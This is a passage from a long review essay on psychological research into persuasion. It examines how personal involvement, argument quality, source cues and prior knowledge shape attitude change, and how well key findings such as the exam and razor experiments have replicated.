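Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990 that a single kind of involvement is enough to explain the results if some of the thinking it produces is biased. On their account, personal relevance makes people think more, while other factors, such as their existing beliefs and knowledge, determine whether that thinking is even-handed. Someone with firm views on abortion has probably heard most of the arguments and has replies ready, so they produce more replies when they think harder about an opposing message. But thinking harder would help a student with no settled view about exams tell good reasons from bad ones.

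Johnson and Eagly had considered this explanation in a footnote to the original paper. They accepted that biased thinking could in principle unite value-relevant and outcome-relevant involvement, but said merging the two would be premature because it required untested assumptions about what people were thinking. They also rejected the idea that caring about a value is just caring intensely about an outcome. But they said new experiments could change their view.

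The available studies could not settle whether value-relevant involvement itself makes people resist persuasion. Ten of the 15 value-relevant studies sorted people by their answers to questions about the issue rather than assigning them to involvement levels at random, so the more involved people may also have been more knowledgeable or more confident. Johnson and Eagly reply that researchers had varied value-relevant involvement in several ways, so a critic would need a separate alternative explanation for each. This is a fair answer to the charge that one hidden difference explains the resistance in every study, but it doesn't address the difference in topics. Value-relevant studies mostly used topics people knew a lot about, such as the Vietnam War, while outcome-relevant studies mostly used topics they had hardly considered. Johnson and Eagly acknowledge that a meta-analysis cannot separate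 the effect of people's knowledge from the effect of their motive.

*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation that Eagly supervised at Purdue University, reports two experiments on outcome-relevant involvement. In the first, greater involvement increased the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones, but only among people who said they knew little about the topic. Because existing knowledge might have reflected some other difference between people, the second experiment varied how much they knew, and the result was the same.

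These experiments give some support to Petty and Cacioppo's position. Outcome-relevant involvement made people more responsive to argument quality only when they didn't know the topic well, so knowledge, rather than the kind of involvement, may explain part of the contrast in the meta-analysis. But the experiments did not vary value-relevant involvement, so they can't show that knowledge explains all of it.

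In *Development and Validation of Value-, Outcome-, and Impression-Relevant Involvement Scales*, Cho and Boster (2005) tried to measure separately the three kinds of involvement that Johnson and Eagly had proposed. They asked 283 students at a New England college about abortion, the death penalty, marijuana, jeans and toothpaste, and the questionnaire items separated into the three kinds. Students with high outcome-relevant involvement were the most inclined to seek information about a topic, for instance by paying attention to articles on it. Impression-relevant involvement was associated with a general tendency to adapt one's behaviour to please other people. Value-relevant and outcome-relevant involvement were both associated with more extreme attitudes.

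This is good evidence that people can distinguish the three kinds of involvement when they describe themselves, and that one person can have more than one kind about the same issue. But none of the students read a persuasive message for the study, so it doesn't show whether the three kinds cause different reactions to one. However, Cho and Boster cite work from 2000 and 2001 as evidence that people with high outcome-relevant involvement think more objectively.

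The psychologists' dispute matters less to the question of whether caring protects people, because both sides agree that people can care a great deal, think hard, and still fail to judge an argument on its merits. They disagree about whether the cause is a separate kind of motivation or the beliefs and knowledge that usually come with that motivation.

### When a trusted source changes how people read the arguments

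People's thinking can also be biased when they have no prior view to defend. Chaiken and Maheswaran showed how in a 1994 experiment in which students judged a new telephone answering machine. Some students believed their judgement was important, while others believed it was unimportant. The product description came either from *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, or from the sales staff of Kmart, a discount chain. The arguments for the machine were strong, weak, or ambiguous.

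When students thought the task was unimportant, the source alone determined their attitudes, whatever the description contained. When they thought it was important, the result depended on the arguments:

- If the arguments clearly contradicted what the source had led students to expect, the students went by the arguments and the source had no effect.
- If clear arguments agreed with the source, the arguments and the source each influenced attitudes independently.
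- If the arguments were ambiguous, both again influenced attitudes, but the source worked partly by changing what students thought about the arguments. Those who believed they were reading *Consumer Reports* had more favourable thoughts about the same description.

These results fit the explanation that cues lose their effect on involved people when the content contradicts the cues. Many experiments deliberately create this situation by using arguments that were pretested as clearly strong or clearly weak. But evidence about a medical treatment, an investment or a political candidate is often mixed, so a trusted source can have more influence on how people interpret it.

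The exam experiment fits this account only partly. Among involved students who heard strong arguments, the source made almost no difference, whereas Chaiken and Maheswaran found that a credible source had an independent effect when it gave good arguments. But the groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Letting the source influence a careful reading is sometimes reasonable. Chaiken and Ledgerwood's definition of systematic processing includes thinking about who is arguing and why. A magazine that tests products and a shop that sells them have different reasons to praise an answering machine, and a buyer should take that into account. But someone who trusts a source for bad reasons may read its ambiguous evidence too generously, and reading it more carefully may not correct the error.

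### Defending an existing view

The heuristic-systematic model implies that people with a defence motive examine arguments unevenly, because they stop thinking once they are confident enough that their view is safe.

Suppose a man has campaigned for years against a waste incinerator near his home. His confidence that he is right is 85 on a 100-point scale, and he wants it to be 90. A report that the incinerator makes people ill raises it to 90, so he has no reason to examine the report further. A report that the incinerator is harmless lowers it to 70, so he goes through the methods to regain his confidence and finds that the researchers studied only 40 households. The first report may have studied only 30, but he didn't check. The flaw he found is real, and his reasons would sound good to anyone who didn't know that he had checked the methods of only one report.

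People with this motive can reject good arguments against their view and accept bad arguments for it. The evidence for these two tendencies differs. The meta-analysis bears on the first, since even strong arguments persuaded people less when their values were involved. Johnson and Eagly conclude that these people must have been thinking in a relatively closed-minded way.

Resistance to strong arguments may not come from a defence motive, because people who already know a lot about an issue have good reason to change their minds less when they hear one new message. In one of the outcome-relevant studies, a 1988 master's thesis by Akiva Liberman, students heard arguments for replacing multiple-choice exams with essay exams, and involvement did not make the strong arguments more persuasive. Johnson and Eagly suggest that the students' long experience of exams outweighed even arguments they admitted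 were strong. This kind of resistance looks the same to an observer as a defence motive. The strong arguments in the meta-analysis also averaged only a little above the middle of the raters' scale, so a well-informed person could reasonably have remained unconvinced.

The meta-analysis did not test whether people accept bad arguments for their own side, because Johnson and Eagly left out the conditions in which the message agreed with the audience. Sherif and his colleagues had assumed that people judge messages close to their own position as fair and factual and distant ones as propaganda, but few of the value-relevant studies measured this. Research on politics offers some support for the assumption. *Biased Systematic Processing* (2016) cites several studies in which politically sophisticated citizens looked for evidence that confirmed their views and were critical of arguments that opposed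 them. Their greater knowledge of politics should help them find flaws in an argument, but it does not make them look for flaws on both sides.

A persuader is likely to have a hard time changing the values of someone who cares deeply about an issue, but may have a much easier time with a message that agrees with those values. For example, a woman who cares deeply about stray animals may pick apart a leaflet against a new shelter, but her strong feelings may also lead her to donate to a fraudulent shelter after reading an appeal that a less committed person would have questioned.

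### Caring without being able to judge

Someone may want to be accurate, have no view to defend, and still be unable to tell whether an argument is good. Both models predict that such people will rely on cues, and the heuristic-systematic model implies that caring more can make them rely on them more.

Suppose the owner of a small shop must decide whether to sign a ten-year lease with a liability clause she can't understand. Because the lease could ruin her, she finds out who drafted it, whether other tenants have signed it, and what the agent thinks. An owner who cared less might not have asked. Her questions are sensible, but the answers help her only if the people she consults are honest and knowledgeable.

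The Purdue dissertation is a useful test of part of this idea because its second experiment varied knowledge directly. Its results seem at first to contradict the models, which treat knowledge as one of the things that enable people to weigh arguments. The people who knew less about the topic were the ones who paid more attention to argument quality when they were involved.

The likely explanation is that there are two ways of knowing little about a topic. A student who has never thought about a proposed university policy has no opinion to protect but can follow a plain argument about it. The shop owner has no opinion about the liability clause and can't understand it either. The messages in this kind of experiment are usually simple enough for any student, so low knowledge would mainly have meant having an open mind. If so, the dissertation is evidence that outcome-relevant involvement helps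 people most when they have no settled view and can follow the arguments. It can't show what people do when they can't follow the arguments. It also can't show whether less knowledgeable people turn to cues, because its two experiments varied the arguments and not the source.

People need some knowledge of a subject to notice that a technical claim about it is wrong, and without it they have to trust somebody. But more knowledge also gives them more material to defend what they already think. Even people with the right knowledge and an open mind need time and attention to use it, and a persuader can take these away by hurrying or distracting them.

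## How well have those findings held up?

If caring protects people from bad arguments, the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments has to widen when people think more. It isn't enough that strong arguments persuade better in general, or that involved people are harder to persuade. This is hard to test because the experimenter is comparing two gaps, and chance can widen or narrow either one. With 18 or 20 students in each group, the exam and razor experiments could reliably detect only a large change. When Johnson and Eagly excluded the Ohio State studies, involvement hardly widened the gap.

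### Combining the studies

In his doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff combined the results of earlier experiments on how supporting information affects attitudes. He thought the elaboration likelihood model was too limited and preferred the elastic capacity model, a theory of attention that Daniel Kahneman published in 1973. In that theory, people's available attention can grow to meet demand, so someone can look harder at the arguments without looking less at the speaker. Stiff published a meta-analysis in 1986, and Petty, Cacioppo and two colleagues replied in 1987.

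In 2015, a larger meta-analysis by Carpenter combined 134 effects from studies that varied argument quality and compared people who were thinking more with those who were thinking less. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an online reference article, reports that strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when people were thinking more, as both models predict.

The effect was weaker in studies that measured attitudes both before and after the message. People who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it. If that is the reason, the stronger results may apply best to people who have not yet taken a position, as Johnson and Eagly also suspected.

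Carpenter also found that ratings of the strength of the experimenters' manipulations did not reliably predict the size of the effect. This is a slight problem for the models, since a sharper contrast in thinking or in argument quality should produce a bigger effect. The reason may only be that such ratings are hard to make.

Simply Psychology calls Carpenter's meta-analysis the strongest confirmation the elaboration likelihood model has received, because it draws on many laboratories. That makes the prediction harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of one research group. But if researchers tend to leave disappointing results unpublished, as Johnson and Eagly thought possible, the average of the published studies will be inflated. The meta-analysis was also about thinking in general. People may think more because they enjoy it or because nothing is distracting them, so the overall result doesn't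 establish that having something at stake has the same effect.

### Need for cognition in large samples

Large replications are a useful check on selective publication because the researchers plan to report the result whatever it is. In Many Labs 3, published in 2016, Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated earlier studies to test whether the quality of student participants changes over a semester. One was a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris, in which argument quality mattered more to people high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking hard.

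FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The 2,365 participants clearly found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, and argument quality explained about 3% of the variation in their responses (a correlation of about .18). The prediction at issue was that this difference would be larger among people who enjoy thinking, but it was not reliably larger.

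Drawing on earlier research, Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016 that the Many Labs procedure had several possible limitations. Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of these and reported in 2017 that a revised procedure produced the predicted pattern but the Many Labs procedure did not.

Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated Luttrell and colleagues' comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. With the revised procedure, argument quality again mattered more to people high in need for cognition (p < .001), although the effect was much smaller than they had found. The revised procedure did not reliably outperform the Many Labs one (p = .135).

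Petty and his colleagues were right that the effect exists and that researchers can find it with a suitable procedure, but it is much smaller than the earlier result suggested, as the replicators said. It remains unclear whether the procedure was the reason Many Labs 3 missed it, because the direct comparison was inconclusive. Ebersole and colleagues still recommend using the revised procedure with large samples in future work.

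Their effect size was *f*² = .025, which means that the interaction explained about 2.5% as much variation as the statistical model left unexplained. If half the participants read strong arguments and half read weak ones, an interaction of this size means that the gap between the two halves grows by about 0.3 standard deviations (95% interval about 0.15 to 0.47) for each standard deviation of need for cognition. If the average gap were about 0.37, roughly what Many Labs 3 found, people one standard deviation above the mean in need for cognition would show a gap of nearly 0.7, while those one standard deviation below would hardly distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

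These replications are the best evidence that argument quality matters more to some people than to others, but they concern a lasting trait. The researchers did not vary how much participants had at stake, so the results make it more plausible that involvement has a similar effect but do not test it.

### The razor advertisement in three countries

In *Does traditional advertising theory apply to the digital world?*, Kerr, Schultz and colleagues (2015) did vary involvement. They repeated the razor experiment in the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia, and concluded that only three of 27 findings had replicated.

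They kept the original design and used sports stars from each country as the celebrities. They replaced the arguments because they thought some of the old claims would no longer seem relevant or persuasive. The new claims came from the websites of three razor manufacturers, and an expert panel matched them as closely as possible to the old ones.

| | Original (1983) | United Kingdom | United States | Australia |
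|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 160 | 315 | 140 | 218 |
| Involved participants who recalled that they would choose a razor | 93% | 70% | 75% | 50% |
| Participants who recognised the celebrities | 94% | 74% | 36% | 36% |
| Did participants like the celebrities more than the ordinary people? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Did participants find the strong arguments more persuasive? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
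| Average rating of the razor, strong minus weak arguments | 2.00 | 0.52 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| Average rating of the razor, celebrities minus ordinary people | 0.45 | −0.55 | −0.35 | −0.12 |

In the United States and Australia, participants found the "strong" arguments no more persuasive than the "weak" ones, so those two samples provide little evidence on whether involvement makes people more sensitive to argument quality. The source of the new arguments may explain this, since a razor company has no reason to put bad arguments for its razors on its own website. In Australia, half of the involved participants also failed to recall the choice that was supposed to make them care.

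The British sample is the fairest test, because participants there did respond to the difference between the arguments. All three results that Kerr and colleagues describe as replicated come from that sample. Strong arguments led to a better opinion of the razor than weak ones (p = .004), but the effect was significant only among uninvolved participants (p = .002, against p = .352 among the involved). Kerr and colleagues call this the exact opposite of the 1983 result. However, their direct test of whether the effect differed between the two groups gave p = .110, so chance could easily have produced the apparent reversal. When the same participants rated how likely they were to buy the razor, argument quality mattered more to the involved group, as it had in 1983. This sample therefore gives no clear evidence for or against the original finding.

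The replication also failed to confirm that attitudes predict intentions better among involved people. In the United States, the correlation between liking the razor and intending to buy it was .33 among involved participants and .53 among the others. In Australia, the correlations were .30 and .45. Chance could readily produce either difference in samples of this size, and the same was true of the difference in the original study, which was in the opposite direction.

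Kerr and colleagues accept that their manipulations were weaker than those in the 1983 study. They argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because some of the manipulations worked quite well, and they suggest that consumers think differently in a faster, digital world. Many Labs 3, published a year later, makes the broadest version of that suggestion unlikely, because its more than two thousand participants still found good arguments more compelling than bad ones. People may now skim advertisements however much they care about the product, but Kerr's experiment can't distinguish this from the effects of poorly chosen arguments and unfamiliar celebrities.

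Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier test of the razor study, a 1990 paper by Cole, Ettenson and others, which followed the original design closely with slightly different products and found little or no support for the model. They also report that the model's originators had argued in a 1987 reply that such failures most likely came from changing or omitting critical features of the model.

That defence is reasonable when participants can't tell strong arguments from weak ones. But it becomes less convincing the more often researchers need it, because a rule that works only with carefully selected materials may not describe much of everyday persuasion. The critics had expectations too, as three of the five replicators had already written that it was time to question the model's validity in *The elaboration likelihood model* (Kitchen, Kerr and colleagues, 2014).

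### How large and dependable are effects in persuasion?

Even successful replications have found smaller effects than the early experiments did. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) gives a benchmark for normal effect sizes. It re-analysed 30 meta-analyses, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis compared two ways of writing a persuasive message, such as with or without a story, or with a strong or weak threat.

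The median average effect was a correlation of about .10, which means that a typical person who got the more effective version was more persuaded than about 58% of those who got the other one. Argument strength had a larger effect than most. Using 13 effects from Carpenter's data, O'Keefe and Hoeken found an average correlation of .19, very close to the .18 from Many Labs 3. Strong arguments therefore had a modest advantage on average under two quite different methods.

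They also calculated prediction intervals. A 95% prediction interval is the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study should fall 95% of the time, whereas a confidence interval gives only the likely range of the average effect across all such studies. For argument strength, the 95% confidence interval is .11 to .27, so the average advantage is fairly secure, but the prediction interval is −.08 to .44. A new study might therefore find a large advantage for strong arguments, none, or a slight disadvantage. The prediction interval included both positive and negative values for 28 of the 30 message choices.

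Dual-process models predict that the effect of argument strength will vary, so the wide interval doesn't refute them. If some studies used attentive audiences and others used indifferent ones, their results should vary. The spread would count against the models if it remained after researchers had sorted the studies by how much people were thinking.

O'Keefe and Hoeken tried this kind of sorting wherever a condition had at least ten effects. Even when they picked the single condition with the largest effect for each message choice, the correlation was typically only .06 higher than the overall average. With the best combination of two conditions, it was .07 higher. In about nine in ten of these best conditions, the prediction interval still included zero.

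This finding bears only indirectly on involvement. O'Keefe and Hoeken had just 13 effects for argument strength, too few to form two groups of ten and compare high with low elaboration. Only nine of the 30 message choices had enough data to examine combinations of two conditions, and two of those nine supplied 135 of the 214 combinations. O'Keefe and Hoeken also considered only conditions that meta-analysts had already coded, and researchers may have overlooked conditions that matter more.

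But it gives a reason to doubt the size of the early results. In the exam experiment, the overall effect of argument quality was equivalent to a correlation of roughly .34, and among involved students alone it was about .49. That increase of .15 is more than twice the typical best case in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review. The much smaller differences that Johnson and Eagly found outside Ohio State look more like the rest of the field. My best guess is that involvement has a real but modest effect, which no single person facing a persuader could count on.

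Persuasion can be strong even when these correlations are small. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that they measured the difference between two messages, and two very effective messages may differ very little in effect. If strong and weak arguments persuade almost equally well, people who hope to resist weak arguments have little reason to be reassured.

### Do carefully formed attitudes resist attack?

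The earlier evidence that careful thought makes attitudes resistant to attack came from comparing people high and low in need for cognition. In *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?*, a master's thesis at Queen's University in Ontario, Lindenberger (2025) tried to directly vary how carefully people thought.

He distinguished how much people actually thought from how much they believed they had thought. Participants read a message that supported their view and later read one that opposed it. In the first experiment, neither factor clearly affected how well their attitudes resisted the opposing message. In the second, he varied the two independently. People who believed they had thought more were, if anything, slightly less resistant, but the effect was marginal, and he found no other meaningful effects.

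Lindenberger says his manipulations may have been too weak, so his failure to find the effect isn't good evidence against it. Petty is among the researchers who plan to continue the work with him, so the result doesn't come from opponents of the model. Still, it leaves the claim that careful thought *causes* resistance less secure than the usual summaries of the model imply.

### Evidence that involvement weakens cues

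The studies above mostly test whether arguments gain influence when people think more. Whether cues lose influence is a separate question, with less evidence. Carpenter's result and the need-for-cognition replications concern argument quality. O'Keefe and Hoeken left out meta-analyses of features outside the message, so their review doesn't settle how much a source's reputation matters to involved people.

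The evidence for this half of the prediction therefore comes largely from the older experiments, of which the razor study by Petty and colleagues gave the clearest result.

Kerr and colleagues tested the celebrity cue again, but the celebrities weren't both widely recognised and better liked than the ordinary people in any of their three countries. Most British participants recognised the celebrities but didn't like them more, while American participants liked them more but mostly didn't recognise them. The endorsers had a significant overall effect only in Britain, where participants preferred the razor when ordinary people recommended it. Kerr and colleagues suggest that consumers have come to trust other consumers more than celebrities. If so, an ordinary person's recommendation may now be the better cue, and the experiment was poorly suited to showing whether cues matter less as people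 become more involved.

Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, tested the trade-off against a rival Bayesian model of argument. In that model, a sensible person always considers both the quality of the evidence and the reliability of its source, because strong evidence from an unreliable source may be worth little. Paying closer attention therefore gives them no reason to ignore the source.

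Madsen and Wong asked participants to judge how strongly a fictitious character would believe a claim after receiving some evidence for it. They varied how much the character thought about the evidence, how good it was, and how reliable the source was. Participants expected both the evidence and the source to matter, and the amount of thinking changed neither effect. This shows how people expect somebody else to reason, which may be quite different from how they respond to a message themselves. But their expectation is sensible, since even a careful reader has reason to consider who is making the argument.

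## What makes an argument strong, and how does it differ from a cue?

Psychologists in this field usually choose their strong and weak arguments with a pretest. They write arguments for a proposal, ask people to think carefully about them, and class an argument as strong if the thoughts people report are mostly favourable, or weak if they are mostly unfavourable. For an experiment published in 1984, Petty and Cacioppo also matched the two sets on features other than persuasiveness, such as how hard they were to understand, according to the Japanese summary *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality and number of arguments").

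Nobody in this procedure has to decide whether an argument is true or logically sound. O'Keefe quotes Petty and Cacioppo's acknowledgement that they "ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious".

### Is the prediction circular?

The elaboration likelihood model defines strong arguments as the ones that persuade better when people think hard. O'Keefe objected in 1990 that this makes the model hard to disprove, and he compared the discovery that strong arguments persuade careful readers to the discovery that bachelors are unmarried. If an experiment finds that supposedly strong arguments persuade careful readers no better than weak ones, a supporter can always answer that the experimenter chose the arguments badly or that the participants weren't really thinking.

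Defenders of the model reply that they use the pretest to detect thinking and never offered it as a theory of good argument. If people's opinions depend on which set of arguments they read, they must have been thinking about the content; otherwise, they probably weren't.

This answers part of the objection. The definition covers only people whom an experimenter has told to think. It leaves open whether students think harder about an exam they may have to take, and whether they then pay less attention to who recommends it. Experiments could disprove either claim, and in studies from outside Ohio State, Johnson and Eagly found little sign that involvement made argument quality matter more. The reasoning becomes circular again if the only evidence that participants weren't thinking is that the prediction failed. Researchers can avoid this by measuring thought separately, as Chaiken did by secretly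 timing her readers.

But the defence also means the experiments show only that involved people agree with arguments that other people liked after thinking about them. They don't show whether those arguments deserved agreement, which we need to know to tell whether involvement protects people from deception.

### What was wrong with the weak arguments?

O'Keefe thinks the strong arguments in these experiments look better by ordinary standards. Their evidence is more relevant, their sources have less to gain, and the promised benefits are more desirable. But the strong and weak messages differ in all of these ways at once, so the experiments can't show which differences people noticed.

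Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, distinguished two qualities that can make an argument strong, which are how likely the promised consequence is and how desirable it is. If someone argues that studying harder will raise your grades, you can ask how likely that is and how much you want higher grades. Areni and Lutz had people rate Petty and Cacioppo's arguments on both qualities. Participants rated the consequences promised by the strong arguments as more desirable than those promised by the weak ones, but no more likely.

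One of the strong arguments for the exam was that graduates would get higher starting salaries, while one of the weak ones was that it would make students more anxious. Students need no training in logic to see that anxiety is a poor reason to want an exam. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, a later review of weak arguments used in studies, similarly found that some referred to less favourable consequences than the strong arguments did, and others to consequences that were irrelevant to the participants.

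Van Enschot-van Dijk, Hustinx and Hoeken checked the original messages against norms of sound argument in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’ Arguments* (2002). Their method sorts arguments into types and supplies critical questions for each. For example, if someone says grades rose because students worked harder, one question is whether something else could explain the rise.

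Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, applied the method to all 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments for the exam. About 90% of their answers about the strong arguments were favourable and 3% were unfavourable, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak arguments. The strong arguments were therefore better by a standard that did not depend on readers' reactions, although only two people applied it. The strong arguments did better on both probability and desirability. Areni and Lutz's participants had noticed only the difference in desirability, so van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues concluded that the weak arguments had both kinds of flaw and that ordinary readers had missed the flaws in probability.

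They then ran an experiment in which only the support for the claims varied. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read a proposal for a compulsory oral exam before graduation, to start either at their own university the next year or at Leiden in about ten years. Every version promised better grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries. The weak version contained three flaws:

- The university where grades had risen by 34% had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period.
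- A university teacher, rather than the education ministry, vouched for the improvement in teaching.
- The evidence about salaries came from a single hotel and catering school.

The two versions produced no significant difference in attitudes, even among students who expected to face the exam. But with only 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the involvement manipulation only modestly affected how involved the students felt. The thoughts the students listed are more informative. Only two of the 302 mentioned the flaws. If that count includes every student, about half the thoughts came from students whose version had no such flaws, but two is still very few.

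In a follow-up, *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken (2006) separately varied how well arguments supported the probability and the desirability of consequences. Better support for desirability made arguments more persuasive, but better support for probability did not. Involvement did not change either result. Hustinx and colleagues think weaknesses in the support for a probability are harder to see.

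These experiments come from one research group and need independent replication, but they fit Areni and Lutz's finding. They also fit O'Keefe's suggestion that careful readers are sensitive to some flaws but not others. His example is that people give a single case too much weight, even when thinking carefully.

Involved students in the original exam experiments may have rejected the weak arguments largely because the benefits described in them had little appeal. If so, the experiments are weaker evidence of how people would respond to a competent persuader, who would promise something attractive and hide the flaw in the evidence.

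### When a list of arguments works as a cue

In their 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo varied the number of arguments separately from their quality. Students read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for an exam requirement that would start in one year or in ten, as in the 1981 experiment. When the exam was ten years off, students were more favourable after nine arguments than after three, and the quality of the arguments made no difference. When it was a year off, quality made a difference, but number, on average, did not.

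That average concealed two opposite effects. Involved students became more favourable after reading more strong arguments and less favourable after reading more weak ones. The uninvolved students seem to have noticed only the length of the list. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength because, in their experience, good cases tend to come with longer and more detailed arguments. This rule may work well enough, but it fails when the arguments in a long list are weak.

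So the same nine sentences, like the list in the cigarette advertisement, can be arguments for one reader and a cue for another. This also helps explain why Chaiken found that six arguments moved involved students more than two did, provided that they found the extra arguments convincing. A persuader that produces many plausible claims, as some AI systems do, should be more persuasive to both kinds of reader.

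The result needs more support. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a follow-up in which some students were highly involved because they could vote on their own final exam questions. Students read either three or nine arguments of moderate quality. Neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant overall effect on any measure. Moderate arguments give careful readers little reason to change their attitudes, but nine should still have impressed the uninvolved students more than three.

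The wording of an argument can also work like a cue. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a 1997 study by Howard that compared familiar sayings with less familiar sentences of similar length and meaning. "Don't put all your eggs in one basket" was more persuasive than "don't risk everything on a single venture" when people were uninvolved, distracted or low in need for cognition. The two sentences give the same reason, so the difference must come from the saying's familiarity.

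### One process or two?

Kruglanski and Thompson think that the distinction between cues and arguments makes no difference to how persuasion works. On their account, people always use a rule they already accept to reason from evidence to a conclusion. Suppose an environmental scientist says that freon, a gas used in refrigerators, destroys the ozone layer and should be banned. One listener accepts the ban because he believes anything that harms the ozone layer should be banned. Another accepts it because he believes that experts are right and that the scientist is an expert. Both listeners combine a general rule with a particular fact, though they use different evidence.

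Many experiments have found that involvement increases the influence of arguments and reduces the influence of cues. Kruglanski and Thompson attribute this to the design of the experiments. They reviewed 13 prominent studies and found that the cue was usually short and simple, such as a sentence about the speaker, while the arguments were longer and harder to process. In every study, the cue also came before the arguments or alongside them. Uninvolved readers may therefore have relied on the source because they didn't have the patience to take in more than a sentence about it.

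Chaiken's 1980 study is an exception that slightly weakens this explanation. Kruglanski and Thompson note that its information about the speaker was roughly as long as his arguments. Her first experiment still produced the usual pattern on average, though not reliably.

A better test makes the cue long and difficult. Kruglanski, Thompson and Scott Spiegel gave students at the University of Maryland a one-page résumé of a fictitious David Whittaker, followed by his letter recommending compulsory exams. In the expert version of the résumé, he had published on the university curriculum, and in the other he had worked on physical education for young children. Everyone read the same six arguments, four fairly weak and two strong. Some students read that the exams might be introduced at their own university the next year, and others that they might be introduced only at universities in the Midwest.

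Another experiment tried to persuade students with arguments alone. They read two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones, and the experimenters varied the quality of the short and long arguments separately. The table shows how much more favourable students were, on a scale from −4 to +4, when they got the better version of each kind of information.

| Information that varied | Advantage under low involvement | Advantage under high involvement |
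|---|---|---|
| One-page résumé: expert or inexpert | −0.53 | 1.17 |
| Two short opening arguments: strong or weak | 1.27 | 0.20 |
| Six longer arguments: strong or weak | 0.08 | 1.61 |

The résumé influenced involved students and had no reliable effect on the others, the reverse of the usual result for an expert source. The short arguments influenced only the uninvolved students, as a cue usually does. In each experiment, the effect differed significantly between low and high involvement (p < .05), although the groups were small.

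Two further experiments varied how much attention students could give to the résumé. All the students expected the exams to affect them, and half had to remember a nine-digit number while they read. This distraction removed the expert's advantage when the résumé was a page long. When it was only two sentences long, the expert had an advantage whether or not students were distracted, so even a short cue influenced people with a personal stake in the issue.

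Defenders of two routes can explain much of this as biased thinking. Whittaker's letter mixed strong and weak arguments, and Chaiken and Maheswaran had already found that a credible source can change how involved people read an ambiguous message. Kruglanski and Thompson tested this explanation using the thoughts students listed afterwards. When the résumé was long, students' thoughts about the exams in general and new arguments of their own accounted for the expert's influence, but their thoughts about the letter's arguments did not. When the résumé was short, thoughts about the letter's arguments did account for it, as Chaiken and Maheswaran's result would suggest.

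Kruglanski and Thompson conclude that the long résumé worked in a way the two-route models don't describe, but this depends on a narrow reading of those models. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo count ideas that readers add themselves as part of elaboration. If an expert's résumé leads someone to think of new reasons for an exam, that fits fairly well with their account of how a source influences careful thought.

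The experiment with short and long arguments is also less damaging than it looks. Petty and Cacioppo never said that everything in a message works as an argument, and their own 1984 experiment had shown otherwise. The short arguments also always came first in the experiment that compared them with long ones, so it doesn't establish whether length or position mattered. Kruglanski and Thompson acknowledge a 1994 study by Haugtvedt and Wegener in which students read two opposing messages of similar strength. The first message influenced involved students more, and the second influenced the others more. Kruglanski and Thompson offer possible reasons for the difference, but the effect of order remains unclear.

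Some attitude changes are hard to describe as reasoning from evidence. Petty and Cacioppo cite experiments in which people's evaluations of nonsense syllables changed through association, and others in which people came to prefer shapes they had been shown too briefly to notice. These experiments support the view that persuasion involves more than one process, but they do not show that people use a different process when they trust an expert than when they follow an argument.

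Kruglanski and Thompson seem right that researchers often confused the kind of information with how easy it was to use. Their results can be explained without assuming a single process of persuasion, but they make it unsafe to assume that involved people ignore information about the source. Involved people may study the source more closely, especially when it takes effort to understand why the source is credible.

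### Persuasive arguments and true arguments

The first strong argument in Petty and Cacioppo's exam materials cited a five-year study by a National Scholarship Achievement Board. According to the study, undergraduates' grade point average had risen by 31% at Duke University since it introduced a comprehensive exam, compared with 8% at similar universities without one.

A student judging this argument can decide from her own wishes whether higher grades would be good. With more effort, she can work out whether something other than the exam might have raised them, though the Nijmegen students seldom seem to have noticed such problems. But, like the readers of the razor advertisement, she can't check the reported figures from the message alone.

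The two judges who applied the norms of sound argument had the same difficulty. Asked whether there was any reason to doubt the rise in grades, they answered no, but there was one. American universities usually calculate grade point averages on a scale that ends at 4, so a rise of 31% would take an average of 3.0 to about 3.9, which is close to top marks for everybody. A reader who knows the scale can catch this by doing the sum. If a persuader had made up a rise of 8% instead, the same check would not have exposed it.

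Careful reading protects people best against information they consider irrelevant, such as a golfer's endorsement of a razor. But Kruglanski and Thompson point out that relevance depends on what a person already believes. A devout reader may find a religious authority more relevant than a flawless secular argument. Someone who distrusts all institutions may prefer a faulty argument to an expert's word. They also cite a 1988 study by Sorrentino and colleagues in which people who strongly preferred certainty were influenced *more* by a source's expertise when the issue affected them personally.

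Whittaker's résumé was made up, and the students who gave weight to it were the ones with a reason to read it closely. O'Keefe argues that relying on experts is often rational, so the students were not being foolish. He lists conditions that the philosopher Douglas Walton set for a reasonable appeal to expertise, including that the person is a genuine expert, the claim falls within their field, other experts agree, and the person can back it up with evidence. A reader can compare the claim with the field named on the résumé, but she has to look beyond the message to find out whether the credentials are genuine or what other experts think.

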